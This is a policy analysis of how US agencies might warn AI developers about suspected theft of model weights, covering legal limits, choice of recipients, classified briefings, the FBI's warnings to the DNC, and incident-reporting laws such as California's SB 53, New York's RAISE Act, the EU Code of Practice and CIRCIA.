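The exceptions apply to contracts, so an agency shouldn't need one to phone a company, but it would need one to keep a contract that supports a site clearance or a secure connection. Few agency heads will want to tell the White House that they still do business with a company the President has attacked, and some may let the contract lapse instead. A standing exception for threat warnings that no official had to request or renew would avoid this, but the memorandum's one-year limit rules it out.

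Section 4(c), which sets up the security partnerships, covers "willing" companies but does not define the word. It could mean companies willing to accept help with security, or companies willing to accept the government's terms in general. The view of Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, is closer to the second in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen lists threat-intelligence sharing and lucrative contracts among the incentives the government offers companies, with termination as the penalty.

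The government can choose its suppliers and needn't pay a company that turns down a contract, but warnings about theft are a bad incentive for accepting the Pentagon's terms. A developer that refuses those terms still has weights that a rival state wants, and the public would share the harm if they were stolen. The White House itself has accused a Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, so foreign laboratories are known to be interested in the developer that has the worst relations with the Pentagon.

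### What a warning is worth to a competitor

If an agency tells developer B that thieves got into developer A through a contractor's account, B can protect its own contractors' accounts, which is the purpose of the warning. But B also learns that A's monitoring failed and that A has been compromised, which A's customers would want to know. If the warning describes what the rival state can do with the stolen model, B might bring forward a release of its own to take advantage of A's difficulties.

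Removing developer A's name from a bulletin may not hide that A was the victim. If the bulletin says that thieves stole model weights from one of five developers, each of the other four may know that it wasn't the victim, which leaves four candidates. Two of them can narrow the list to three by sharing what they know, and all four together can identify A.

An agency can require recipients to use a warning only for security, as the Frontier Model Forum does with its members' information. This rule is hard to enforce once the head of sales has read the warning, so it's better to send it to named security staff and forbid them to pass on anything about another company.

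Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes fear. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished technical information, such as the signature of a malicious file, from competitively sensitive information, such as prices and business plans. A warning that goes only from an agency to a company raises even less concern because it involves no agreement between competitors.

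When one developer tells another which internet address to block, it is sharing technical information. The difficulty starts when they discuss what to do next. If they agree to delay their next models until both have better security, they are restricting what customers can buy, however good their reasons.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 will make lawyers more nervous about such conversations. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The 2014 statement would offer limited reassurance in a case like this, because it describes how two agencies intend to enforce the law and doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

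Anthropic's chief executive asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Meserole had asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Guidance also seems the better way to handle stolen weights. It could confirm that developers may share indicators and details of how a thief got in, but that each must decide alone whether to delay a model.

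People could also profit from a warning by trading stock. American law generally forbids people to trade on important undisclosed information that they have a duty to keep confidential, and the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that this applies to federal officials. A suspected theft can count as important even if it is uncertain, because the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. If a theft would cut a company's value by a tenth, a 31% chance of one is an expected loss of about 3%, which many investors would want to know about.

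Some large developers have also invested in others, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI, so a warning that circulates in the Frontier Model Forum may reach the victim's shareholders. Each company can list the people who have seen the warning and bar them from trading in the affected shares. But the theft may never be proved or disproved, and a ban that lasts until it is could last for years. The agency should therefore tell recipients if it later judges the theft less likely, so that their lawyers can consider lifting the ban.

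### Three rules for choosing who hears

Suppose an agency has confirmed that thieves got into developer A's systems through a contractor's account. The agency thinks they probably tried the same thing at four other developers, and estimates a 30% chance that they succeeded at each. B is a large American developer, C is a large developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, D is a start-up, and E is a large French company.

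As in the earlier warnings, searching contractors' accounts costs a developer $20 million, and simple precautions cost $3 million. If thieves got in, the search averts $80 million of harm and the precautions avert $40 million. Each company that receives the search warning adds $2 million of risk to the agency's source. Requesting the precautions in a bulletin adds $5 million in total, because the thieves will probably read it too.

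| Rule | Who hears what | Expected net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Victims only | A gets the search warning | 58 |
| All developers above a capability threshold | A, B, C and E get the search warning | 64 |
| General bulletin with a private annex | All five get the bulletin, and A also gets the search warning | 89 |

Warning only company A is simple and keeps its break-in private. But if the break-ins are independent, there is a 76% chance that thieves also got into at least one of the other four companies, and none of those companies would know to check for one.

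The threshold's main advantage is that it leaves officials less room for favouritism, because C qualifies however badly it gets on with the Pentagon. Mitch and colleagues base their threshold for compulsory security standards on the computing power used to train a model, and an agency could use the same measure for warnings. That measure would miss D, along with any company that stores other developers' weights but trains no large models itself. The rule also has little benefit here because the agency would be asking for an expensive search at companies where there was probably no break-in. If the agency asked B, C and E only for precautions, at the same risk to the source, the benefit would rise to $79 million.

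The bulletin does best because it reaches D and asks for less. It still does better than warning A alone if the precautions avert only $15 million of harm at each company the thieves entered, or if the risk to the source rises from $5 million to $35 million. The threshold rule has a much smaller margin for error, and does worse than warning A alone if each extra recipient adds more than $4 million of risk.

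These figures support warning many developers, partly because attackers so often get in through contractors' accounts that a warning about them reveals little about its source. A warning based on a single informer's remark would reveal more.

The agency should probably warn A a day or two before the bulletin goes out. Otherwise the thieves could read the bulletin and erase their traces before A has copied its logs. A longer delay would be hard to justify to the other four.

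Sending an annex only to A would also help the other companies identify the victim. The agency could avoid this by giving every company a private annex on the same day as the bulletin. It has something useful to tell each of them, because it thinks the thieves tried to steal from all of them. E's annex would go through the French government. If an official wanted to withhold C's annex, the agency could require a written reason that would apply equally to B. A risk to the source might meet that test, but a contract dispute would not.

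## Acting on a classified warning inside a company

If an agency decides that a developer needs the full classified account and not just a tear line, it may find that only two or three people at the company can lawfully hear it, and that none of them knows how to search the logs.

### How a company gets access to secrets

Besides finding a sponsor, a company seeking a site clearance must be American and have a record of lawful conduct, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations. The senior manager, a security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must hold clearances. The government can exempt other top managers if the company formally excludes them from classified matters, so a developer can have a Top Secret clearance while its chief scientist has none.

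The government also checks for foreign influence, which could be a problem for AI developers that raise money from investors around the world. Under eCFR rules, a company fails this check if a foreign investor could use its power over management to get access to classified information, even if the investor has never tried. A company with a small foreign shareholder may only need a board resolution that keeps the shareholder away from this information. A company controlled by a foreign investor may have to sign an agreement that denies the investor a board majority.

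Even a cleared company may not be allowed to keep secret documents, because the government approves storage separately. The most sensitive intelligence needs a specially accredited room. If the company doesn't have one, its executives must travel to a government office to read the report, and leave any notes there.

For individuals, the main obstacle to getting a clearance is time. Company staff now wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs. Its *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 and 156 days in March 2026, but those figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases. More than half of the 243 days pass after investigators have finished, while officials decide. The wait may get longer, because the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January to over 152,000 by the summer, according to the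 Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). None of these figures is very reliable. *What DCSA Actually Does* cites a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, which found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

An applicant with a clean record can sometimes get temporary access sooner, for up to a year, but a foreign citizen can't. DCSA, the defence agency that runs most background checks, says in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* that a foreign citizen may receive only a "Limited Access Authorization", which goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project it was issued for. It is meant for rare cases where a contract urgently needs unusual skills and no suitable American is available. It also excludes intelligence information, so it would not cover a warning about stolen weights.

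Companies without classified contracts may be able to get clearances another way. *6 U.S.C. § 662 (Clearances)*, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to open clearance applications to the owners of critical infrastructure and to anyone else the Secretary considers appropriate. The department's officials then do much of the work that a company's own security officer would otherwise do. The Cipher Brief has urged the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which would strengthen developers' claim to these clearances, but the Secretary could offer them without that designation.

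If there is no time for any of this, the agency can give an uncleared executive a one-time briefing. The executive normally signs a nondisclosure agreement and hears about only one matter, in a secure room. *Sec. 117.52 Applicability*, from an older text of the Pentagon's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, says the usual system for contractors doesn't limit agency heads' power to show classified information to people they choose. Hersman recommends such briefings because clearing company staff will remain slow. They work well for delivering a warning but badly for discussing it afterwards, since the executive goes back to an office without a secure phone.

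### The first 72 hours

Suppose that in mid-June the agency in the invented case briefs the developer's chief executive and security chief, who both hold clearances. It tells them there is about a 30% chance that someone stole the company's weights. If so, the thief probably copied them last October using the account of a contractor who maintains the backup servers.

Neither executive can check this, and the engineers who can don't have security clearances. The engineer who knows the backup servers best is Canadian. The developer keeps its access logs for nine months, longer than most companies do, but it will start deleting October's logs in about two weeks.

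The executives should first find out what they may do, because they can't act on a report marked ORCON without its originator's permission. Before the briefing ends, they should agree with the agency on which orders they may give and on a truthful sentence to use when someone asks why. They should also request a tear line for the engineers immediately, since the agency may take seven days to answer.

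They can give three useful orders without explaining the reason, provided that each is broad enough:

| Order | Broad version | Version that gives the secret away |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | Stop deleting any logs or backups | Save the backup servers' logs from October |
| Replace passwords and keys | Do so for all contractors and everyone who can reach the weights | Do so for one contractor |
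| Search | Look for bulk copying by any account in the past nine months | Look at one account in October |

On Monday the company should copy the logs to a place that the staff who run the backup servers can't reach. If it replaced the passwords first, an intruder who still had access would know that someone had noticed and might erase the evidence. It can replace the passwords on Tuesday, once the copy is safe. The change may still alarm an insider, but they will no longer be able to destroy the copied logs.

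The breadth of the search makes it slow. Suppose 50 accounts can reach the weights, and an engineer needs a day to check one month of one account. Checking nine months of all 50 would take one engineer 450 days, or a team of 20 more than three weeks. If the tear line mentioned contractors, who hold ten of the accounts, the team would need only four and a half days. If it also mentioned the last three months of the year, they would need a day and a half. The agency may well allow the first detail and refuse the second, because only some of the laboratory's staff know when the files arrived.

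AI agents could do much of this reading faster, which makes a broad search more practical. But the executives can't guide the search by typing what they know into the company's own model, because its servers and logs aren't approved for classified information.

Suppose a company's engineers have found 40 unusual transfers. In one, a contractor's account read two terabytes on a night in October, and an engineer has marked it "probably a backup". If the chief executive asks about that transfer alone, the engineers will guess that somebody told the company where to look. It is safer to have all 40 checked against the backup schedule. If the October transfer matches no scheduled backup, the company has evidence from its own unclassified records, which it can normally show to people who don't know about the classified briefing.

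But the executives should go back to the agency before they act on that evidence. Questioning the contractor could alert an accomplice, and calling the contractor's employer would tell another company about the suspected theft. They should also go back if the search is too broad to finish in time, or if they want to take a step that wouldn't pass as routine, such as postponing a release. Even if they find nothing, they should tell the agency which accounts and months the engineers checked, so that its analysts can revise the 30% estimate.

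### The FBI's calls to the Democratic National Committee

In September 2015 an FBI agent called the main switchboard of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party's national organisation. The call was transferred to the help desk and then to Yared Tamene, a contractor who ran the committee's IT. The case involved ordinary political espionage against the DNC's network and email rather than theft of model weights, but Tamene was in much the same position as the uncleared engineers. The agent had secret information and wanted him to search for an intruder, but couldn't tell him enough to do it.

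Tamene described the FBI agent's calls under oath in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017). The agent asked him to look for web traffic to an address with a particular ending, but gave no dates and no source or destination addresses. The agent said the intruders might be a group called the Dukes. He also asked for stealth, so Tamene told his supervisor in person or by phone and kept the matter out of the Democratic National Committee's email. The team searched its logs and found nothing.

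The agent kept in touch about once a month. His information came from other intelligence agencies and was several weeks old when he passed it on. In November he mentioned Russians. When he met Tamene in February 2016, he handed over a few strips of paper with the times of suspicious traffic in December. Tamene found the times "hugely helpful", but the addresses were still blacked out and the search again found nothing.

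In April the FBI asked for about 15 gigabytes of email logs. Tamene thought this needed legal advice and insisted on involving the committee's lawyers and chief operating officer. On 28 April, the day before the logs went to the FBI, his team noticed someone opening several users' password vaults. The intruder turned out to be a different Russian group, Fancy Bear. The committee then hired the security firm CrowdStrike, whose tools uncovered the full extent of the intrusions within days, including the one by the group the FBI had been calling about for seven months.

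The most famous failure was in authenticating the caller. A December 2016 New York Times article, reposted by UAE Daily Eye, quotes an internal memo in which Tamene wrote that he couldn't distinguish the FBI agent's first call from "a prank call". According to the Times, this was partly why he didn't look very hard. Graham Cluley's *The shocking failure in how the FBI warned the DNC* quotes another passage, in which Tamene says he didn't return the agent's calls in October because he had nothing to report. He later told the House committee that he had taken the warning very seriously and always spoke to the agent when he called again. The memo is probably the better guide to what he thought that autumn, because it was written earlier and by 2017 he had more reason to stress his diligence. But doubt about the caller can't explain the whole delay, since the two had met by February and the search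 still failed.

The recipient's lack of seniority probably did more damage. Tamene could search logs, but he needed approval to buy a new firewall, which wasn't in use until March. Nobody with the power to hire a specialist firm seems to have treated the warning as urgent until April. CyberScoop's *Final Senate Intel report details remarkable contact between Trump campaign, Russian spies* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee found the FBI had no formal process for escalating its warning within the DNC and should have escalated it much sooner. The committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* reports that most of the government officials it interviewed, including the national security adviser, first learned of the intrusion from the press.

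The lack of detail is the hardest failure to judge. Tamene called the information "frustrating in how redacted it was", and his team didn't realise that security firms also wrote about the Dukes under the names Cozy Bear and APT29. But he wasn't sure that his team could have found the group with its tools, even with better information. The FBI might have helped most by advising the chief executive to hire specialists to search the whole network, which wouldn't have required revealing anything secret.

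The problem arose even though the FBI was willing to call. Its procedures favoured notifying victims even when this might interfere with another investigation or operation, according to EPIC's *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019). The FBI also got new evidence from the DNC's intruders every few weeks, which it would not get from a thief who copies a model and leaves.

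### What executives can tell directors, insurers and staff

The nondisclosure agreement is between the executive and the government, so neither the board nor the company's lawyers can release the executive from it. The executive may personally face prosecution for disclosing too much.

Directors are responsible for overseeing serious risks, so they will want to know why the company suddenly spent $20 million on security. Executives can report what they ordered, what it cost and what the engineers found, but they may not be allowed to say what prompted it. A dishonest executive could use that secrecy to hide an ordinary mistake. A director who has a security clearance and doesn't work for the company could check the executives' explanation. The foreign-ownership rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) already require some companies with a foreign investor on the board to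 have such a director, and other developers could do the same.

Insurers are harder to deal with. Cyber insurance policies often require prompt notice of anything that might lead to a claim, and an insurer may ask on a renewal form whether managers know of a possible breach. Answering "no" after the Monday briefing could be a false statement that voids the policy, while answering "yes" could disclose classified information. The executives should ask the agency to approve wording they can give the insurer, and consult a lawyer with a security clearance. Once the engineers find the October transfer, the company can notify the insurer based on its own logs. That discovery may also start legal deadlines for reporting to regulators.

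The company can withhold details from staff but shouldn't lie to them. If the security chief calls the search a routine audit and the engineers later learn otherwise, they will doubt the next audit that really is routine. Saying "We're checking for unusual copying and I can't discuss why" is honest, though it reveals that there is a reason. The executives should also avoid suspending the contractor because of the briefing, since it concerned the contractor's account and a thief may have stolen the password.

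### How to make the next warning easier to act on

The obvious remedy is to get security clearances for more employees, ideally two or three engineers who can search the logs themselves. Another cleared executive would still have to rely on the same uncleared team. The developer must start the process about eight months before it needs the engineers, and foreign citizens aren't eligible. If the best engineer for the job is a foreign citizen, a cleared colleague will have to learn that engineer's part of the system in advance.

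The agency could instead make unclassified warnings the default. The whole team could then work on the problem at once, and the company wouldn't need secure rooms or special permissions. The warning would lose detail, but in the walk-through the engineers needed only the word "contractors" to cut a search of more than three weeks to less than one. The Cipher Brief recommends using both classified and unclassified channels, and the two work best together. If the agency wrote the tear line before it briefed the executives, the engineers could start on Monday, and the executives could use what they learned in the briefing to judge how far the search should go.

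Government specialists could also work at the company and search the logs themselves. Hersman suggests liaison postings and a reserve of experts whom the government vets in advance and calls up when needed. An official who arrived the day after a secret briefing would attract as much notice as a strange order, so this works only if the official is there all year. Developers might also object to a permanent official who can see their research and customers' data. They could limit that access by letting the official run searches only with one of their own engineers present.

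Agreeing on procedures in advance is cheaper and helps hide the reason for an order. The agency and the developer could define a few standard responses, such as preserving all logs or replacing every contractor's password. The agency could then ask an uncleared security chief to carry out one of them without revealing any intelligence. The company could also practice these responses in regular drills, so that a real order would be less likely to stand out.

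Suppose an insider who helped the thief thinks there is a 5% chance that the company has received a secret warning this week. If it has, there is an 80% chance that it will replace everyone's passwords without explanation. The insider's suspicion after seeing this happen depends on how often the company does it anyway:

| Unexplained password changes in normal times | Insider's estimate that there was a warning |
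|---|---|
| Once every four years | 90% |
| Twice a year | 52% |
| Once a month | 15% |

Monthly changes are affordable if software makes them automatically. Full searches are too expensive to repeat that often, but the company could search a few randomly chosen accounts each month and add the suspicious account when necessary.

Drills would also have exposed most of what went wrong at the DNC. A test call from the FBI would show whether the switchboard operator knew where to send it, whether the person who answered could verify the caller, and how long it took to reach someone who could authorize spending. The developer should run a drill at night or on a holiday, and at least one when the security chief is away.

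## When a suspected theft must be reported under incident laws

A developer can have proof that someone stole its model's weights and still have no legal duty to report it. As of December 2026, California is the only US state with a frontier AI incident law in force, and that law covers stolen weights only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. New York's law has the same condition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress ordered a broader reporting duty for critical infrastructure in 2022, but officials had not finished the rule by mid-November 2026. A suspicion may be enough to start the reporting deadline running under a voluntary European code, and it is enough under the Pentagon's rules for companies that handle secrets.

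| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who gets the report | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | "Discovering" a theft that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | "Reasonable belief" in such a theft | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual report, but the department may pass reports to other agencies | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
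| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (in force) | Becoming aware of a serious incident | Five days for stolen weights under the Code | EU AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SEC rule (in force) | A listed company's decision that an incident is material | Four business days | The public | None, but the Attorney General can allow a delay | Depends on the case |
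| Critical-infrastructure act (rule unfinished) | "Reasonably believing" that an incident occurred | 72 hours | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests | Subpoena, then a lawsuit |

### The state laws and their injury condition

California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". In the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exfiltration of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A rival state that uses a stolen model to break into foreign networks will try to hide which model it used, so the developer may never learn that the theft led to a death or injury. Even if the developer does find out, its report will come after the harm.

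Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that causes more than $1 billion in damage. A stolen model could carry out such an attack, but here too the duty to report begins only after the damage has occurred.

The same act's whistleblower section defines incidents more widely, counting a theft that causes only "damage to, or loss of, property". The section protects employees whose job is to deal with such incidents, but they may disclose only a catastrophic danger to the public or a breach of the act's safety rules. If a company lawfully keeps quiet about a theft, an engineer there has no breach to disclose and would have to argue that the stolen model poses a catastrophic danger to the public.

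New York's trigger looks much closer to suspicion. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. But even a developer that is certain of a theft has to report it only if it believes the theft caused death or injury.

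Illinois has passed a similar law, whose duties start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, had the same injury condition and would have required reports to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

These state laws may not last. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June, and *Senate AI bill would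 let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws. In late October, *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) still listed all three state laws as enacted, and no federal law appears to have displaced them since. Displacing them would have little effect on the reporting of stolen weights, since none of the three requires a report until someone is hurt.

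### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident lists harms such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property, but doesn't mention the theft of a model.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists exfiltration of weights among the incidents that signatories must report, with follow-up reports until they have resolved the incident. The Code is voluntary, as its drafters explain in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that a theft with no visible victims isn't a serious incident under the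 Act.

It is debatable whether suspicion is enough to require signatories to report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a signatory must report within two days if its model "is reasonably suspected to have caused" serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The Code takes the same approach to cybersecurity breaches. In these cases something has plainly gone wrong and the doubt is about whether the model was responsible, whereas with suspected weight theft the doubt is usually about whether anything happened at all. A cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting a well-supported suspicion, but the wording allows a company to wait until it has found a breach.

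### The American rule for listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The disclosure must include the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, according to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*.

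The reporting period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, so a suspicion alone doesn't start it. The company must decide whether the incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it. The largest companies also have the most room to decide that a theft isn't material. A training cost of $200 million is tiny compared with the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Investors may care far more about the loss of Google's lead over its competitors, but that is much harder to measure in the days after a discovery.

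Developers without publicly traded securities have no such duty. The duty may eventually end for listed companies too, because the SEC has received a joint petition to rescind it.

### The unfinished rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, would do the most to bring a suspected theft to the government's attention, because it does not make reporting depend on injury. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

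The 2024 proposal would cover most organisations that are in a critical infrastructure sector and too big to count as small businesses. The law doesn't treat AI as its own sector, but information technology is one, so large AI developers would probably have to report. A theft of weights should qualify as an incident because the proposal's definition includes any substantial loss of confidentiality.

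The final rule could be narrower. Mascellino notes that many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer organisations. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) suggests that public meetings in June offered clues to what CISA will change, but these are too uncertain for developers to plan around.

The Pentagon's rules set a much lower threshold for companies with a site clearance, which must promptly report to the FBI any "actual, probable or possible espionage" at any of their locations. A 31% chance that a rival state copied a company's weights would very likely count as possible espionage. This duty doesn't apply to developers without a clearance.

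### The invented case at three moments

The developer's legal position changes as its evidence improves. First, an agency tells two executives in a classified briefing that there is a 31% chance of theft. Then the developer's engineers find that a contractor's account read two terabytes one night in October, in a transfer that matches no scheduled backup. Finally, specialists recover network records showing that the data went to a rented server abroad, though nobody is known to have been hurt.

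| Law | Classified tip | Unexplained transfer | Proof of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report | No report | No report |
| New York, from January 2027 | No report | No report | No report |
| EU Code, if the developer signed it | Probably no report | Arguably within five days | Within five days |
| SEC, if the developer is listed | No report, but executives should start assessing the risk | Only if the company decides it is material | Four business days after that decision |
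| CIRCIA, as proposed | Doubtful | Probably within 72 hours, after a quick check | Within 72 hours |
| Rules for cleared companies | The government already knows | Prompt report to the FBI | Prompt report to the FBI |

If a developer is privately held, has no site clearance and hasn't signed the Code, no incident law would clearly require it to tell the government about a suspected theft of weights at any of the three moments. The developer could still have received the tip through a one-time agency briefing to its executives. The developer's contracts might require it to tell customers or insurers, and privacy laws would apply if the thief also took personal data.

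A developer that suspected a theft would have to be careful about what it said in public. Californian law forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A press officer who hadn't heard about the suspected theft could safely write that the company has no evidence of one, but a chief executive who approved that statement after seeing network records that suggested a theft would have trouble defending it.

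### Whether a classified tip counts as knowledge

Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its senior executives learn in their jobs, even if the executives can't repeat it to anyone. It is less clear whether the agency's estimate in the tip gives them what New York's law calls "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". No law attaches a percentage to those words. A company told that there was a 31% chance of theft could reasonably say it believed there had probably been none, but not after a positive fingerprint test had raised the figure to 96%.

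Between those points, two people in the same company can reach very different conclusions from the same log entry. Suppose there is a 60% chance of finding an unexplained transfer like the October one if someone stole the weights, and a 5% chance if nobody did. For the executives, who started at 31%, the transfer raises the probability of theft to 84%. An engineer who doesn't know about the tip and started at 1% should raise it to only about 11%.

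The time limit for reporting starts when the executives hear about the transfer if their belief is the one that counts, but it may not start for weeks if the engineer's is. In its 2024 proposal, CISA expected technical experts to reach a reasonable belief after a few hours of checking, without waiting for executives. That makes sense for an ordinary break-in, where the experts know most. After a classified tip, relying on the experts' belief would let the company delay its report simply because the law forbids the executives to tell the engineers why the transfer matters.

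The final rule could settle this by requiring a company to consider everything its officers know when it assesses evidence from its own systems. A tip alone would then never start the reporting period, but it would affect how seriously the company had to take any evidence it found afterwards.

### Reporting what the company may not disclose

Reporting the October transfer also avoids most of the secrecy problem. California's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. A developer could answer all of this from its own logs without mentioning the briefing.

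A developer whose only evidence is a classified tip from an agency generally can't report the suspected theft, because state emergency officials and the EU's AI Office can't lawfully receive the agency's secrets from a company executive. SB 53 partly provides for such conflicts. It doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The second exception may not cover a nondisclosure agreement that the executive signed personally, since the developer isn't a party to it, but the federal law on classified information would still override SB 53.

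Even a report that contains no secrets can reach more people than the intelligence agency would like. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to national security, but the intelligence agency may be the only body that knows those risks. The intelligence agency should therefore read the draft before the developer files it. If it can't do so within 72 hours, the developer should send a short factual report on time and add to it later, which the state laws allow.

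A listed company's SEC disclosure is public, so the rival suspected of the theft can read it. The Attorney General can delay the disclosure after finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a final period of up to 60. After those 120 days, only the SEC can grant more time.

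AT&T used this procedure in 2024, after hackers copied records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April, the Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company disclosed it on 12 July. Those few months gave investigators time to pursue the hackers, but a human source in a rival laboratory could be in danger for years.

A separate SEC rule forbids companies to include classified information in their filings. The company has to file an agency's statement in place of what it left out, so the filing can still show that such information exists. It is again safer to write the disclosure from the company's own logs. The agency should also contact the Justice Department before the engineers finish their search, because four business days leave little time to explain the risk to an official who has never heard of the case.

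### The 2023 OpenAI breach

An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and the company decided for itself how to respond. The New York Times's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024) reports that the intruder took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology, but didn't reach the systems that held the company's models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but didn't tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

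They may have been right, but the agencies best placed to check couldn't do so without knowing about the breach. If an agency had later seen OpenAI's ideas in a foreign laboratory, it would also have lacked an important piece of evidence about how they got there.

The state laws would not require a report of this breach today, since the intruder took know-how rather than weights. The European code might have required one if OpenAI considered the breach serious enough. If its final rule covers developers, CIRCIA is the American law most likely to apply, because it isn't limited to what happens to a model. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the exposure of research discussions on a forum was a "substantial" loss of confidentiality.

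### The incentive not to look

Under most of these laws, the reporting deadline starts to run when a company learns certain facts, so a company can avoid the duty to report by not investigating. At a 31% chance of theft, the $5 million search from the earlier example is worth $12.4 million to a company that would bear $40 million of the harm, for a net gain of $7.4 million. If finding a theft also meant a public disclosure that cost $60 million in lost business, the expected cost of disclosure would be $18.6 million, and the company would lose $11.2 million on average by searching. If it meant a confidential report that cost the company $5 million instead, searching would still bring an average net gain of about $5.9 million.

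Larger fines for failing to report wouldn't solve this, because a company that doesn't investigate has nothing to report. California has a partial remedy, which depends on how much each developer chooses to promise. The state requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights and identify critical safety incidents, and can fine them for breaking it. A developer that has promised to investigate unusual access to its weights would therefore risk a fine by ignoring the October transfer.

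Investigations by other regulators could make companies even more reluctant to write things down. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. There is no public sign that the commission is investigating stolen weights.

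Such a demand can still cover an incident that no law required the company to report. Investigators could read an engineer's note that a transfer was "probably a backup" a year after it was written, and a lawyer who foresees this may tell the engineers to discuss later suspicious transfers by phone. The company would then have a worse record of its own investigation, and an agency trying to date the theft would have less evidence. However, a company that expects questions from a regulator also has a reason to investigate properly.

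### A lower trigger with confidential filing

A better rule would require a developer to report confidentially once it reasonably believes that someone has copied its weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The main argument for this rule is that the evidence in the developer's logs disappears before anyone sees the harm from stolen weights. A report within 72 hours would let an agency compare the October transfer with what its source overheard. Voluntary sharing allows the same comparison, but only when a company is willing.

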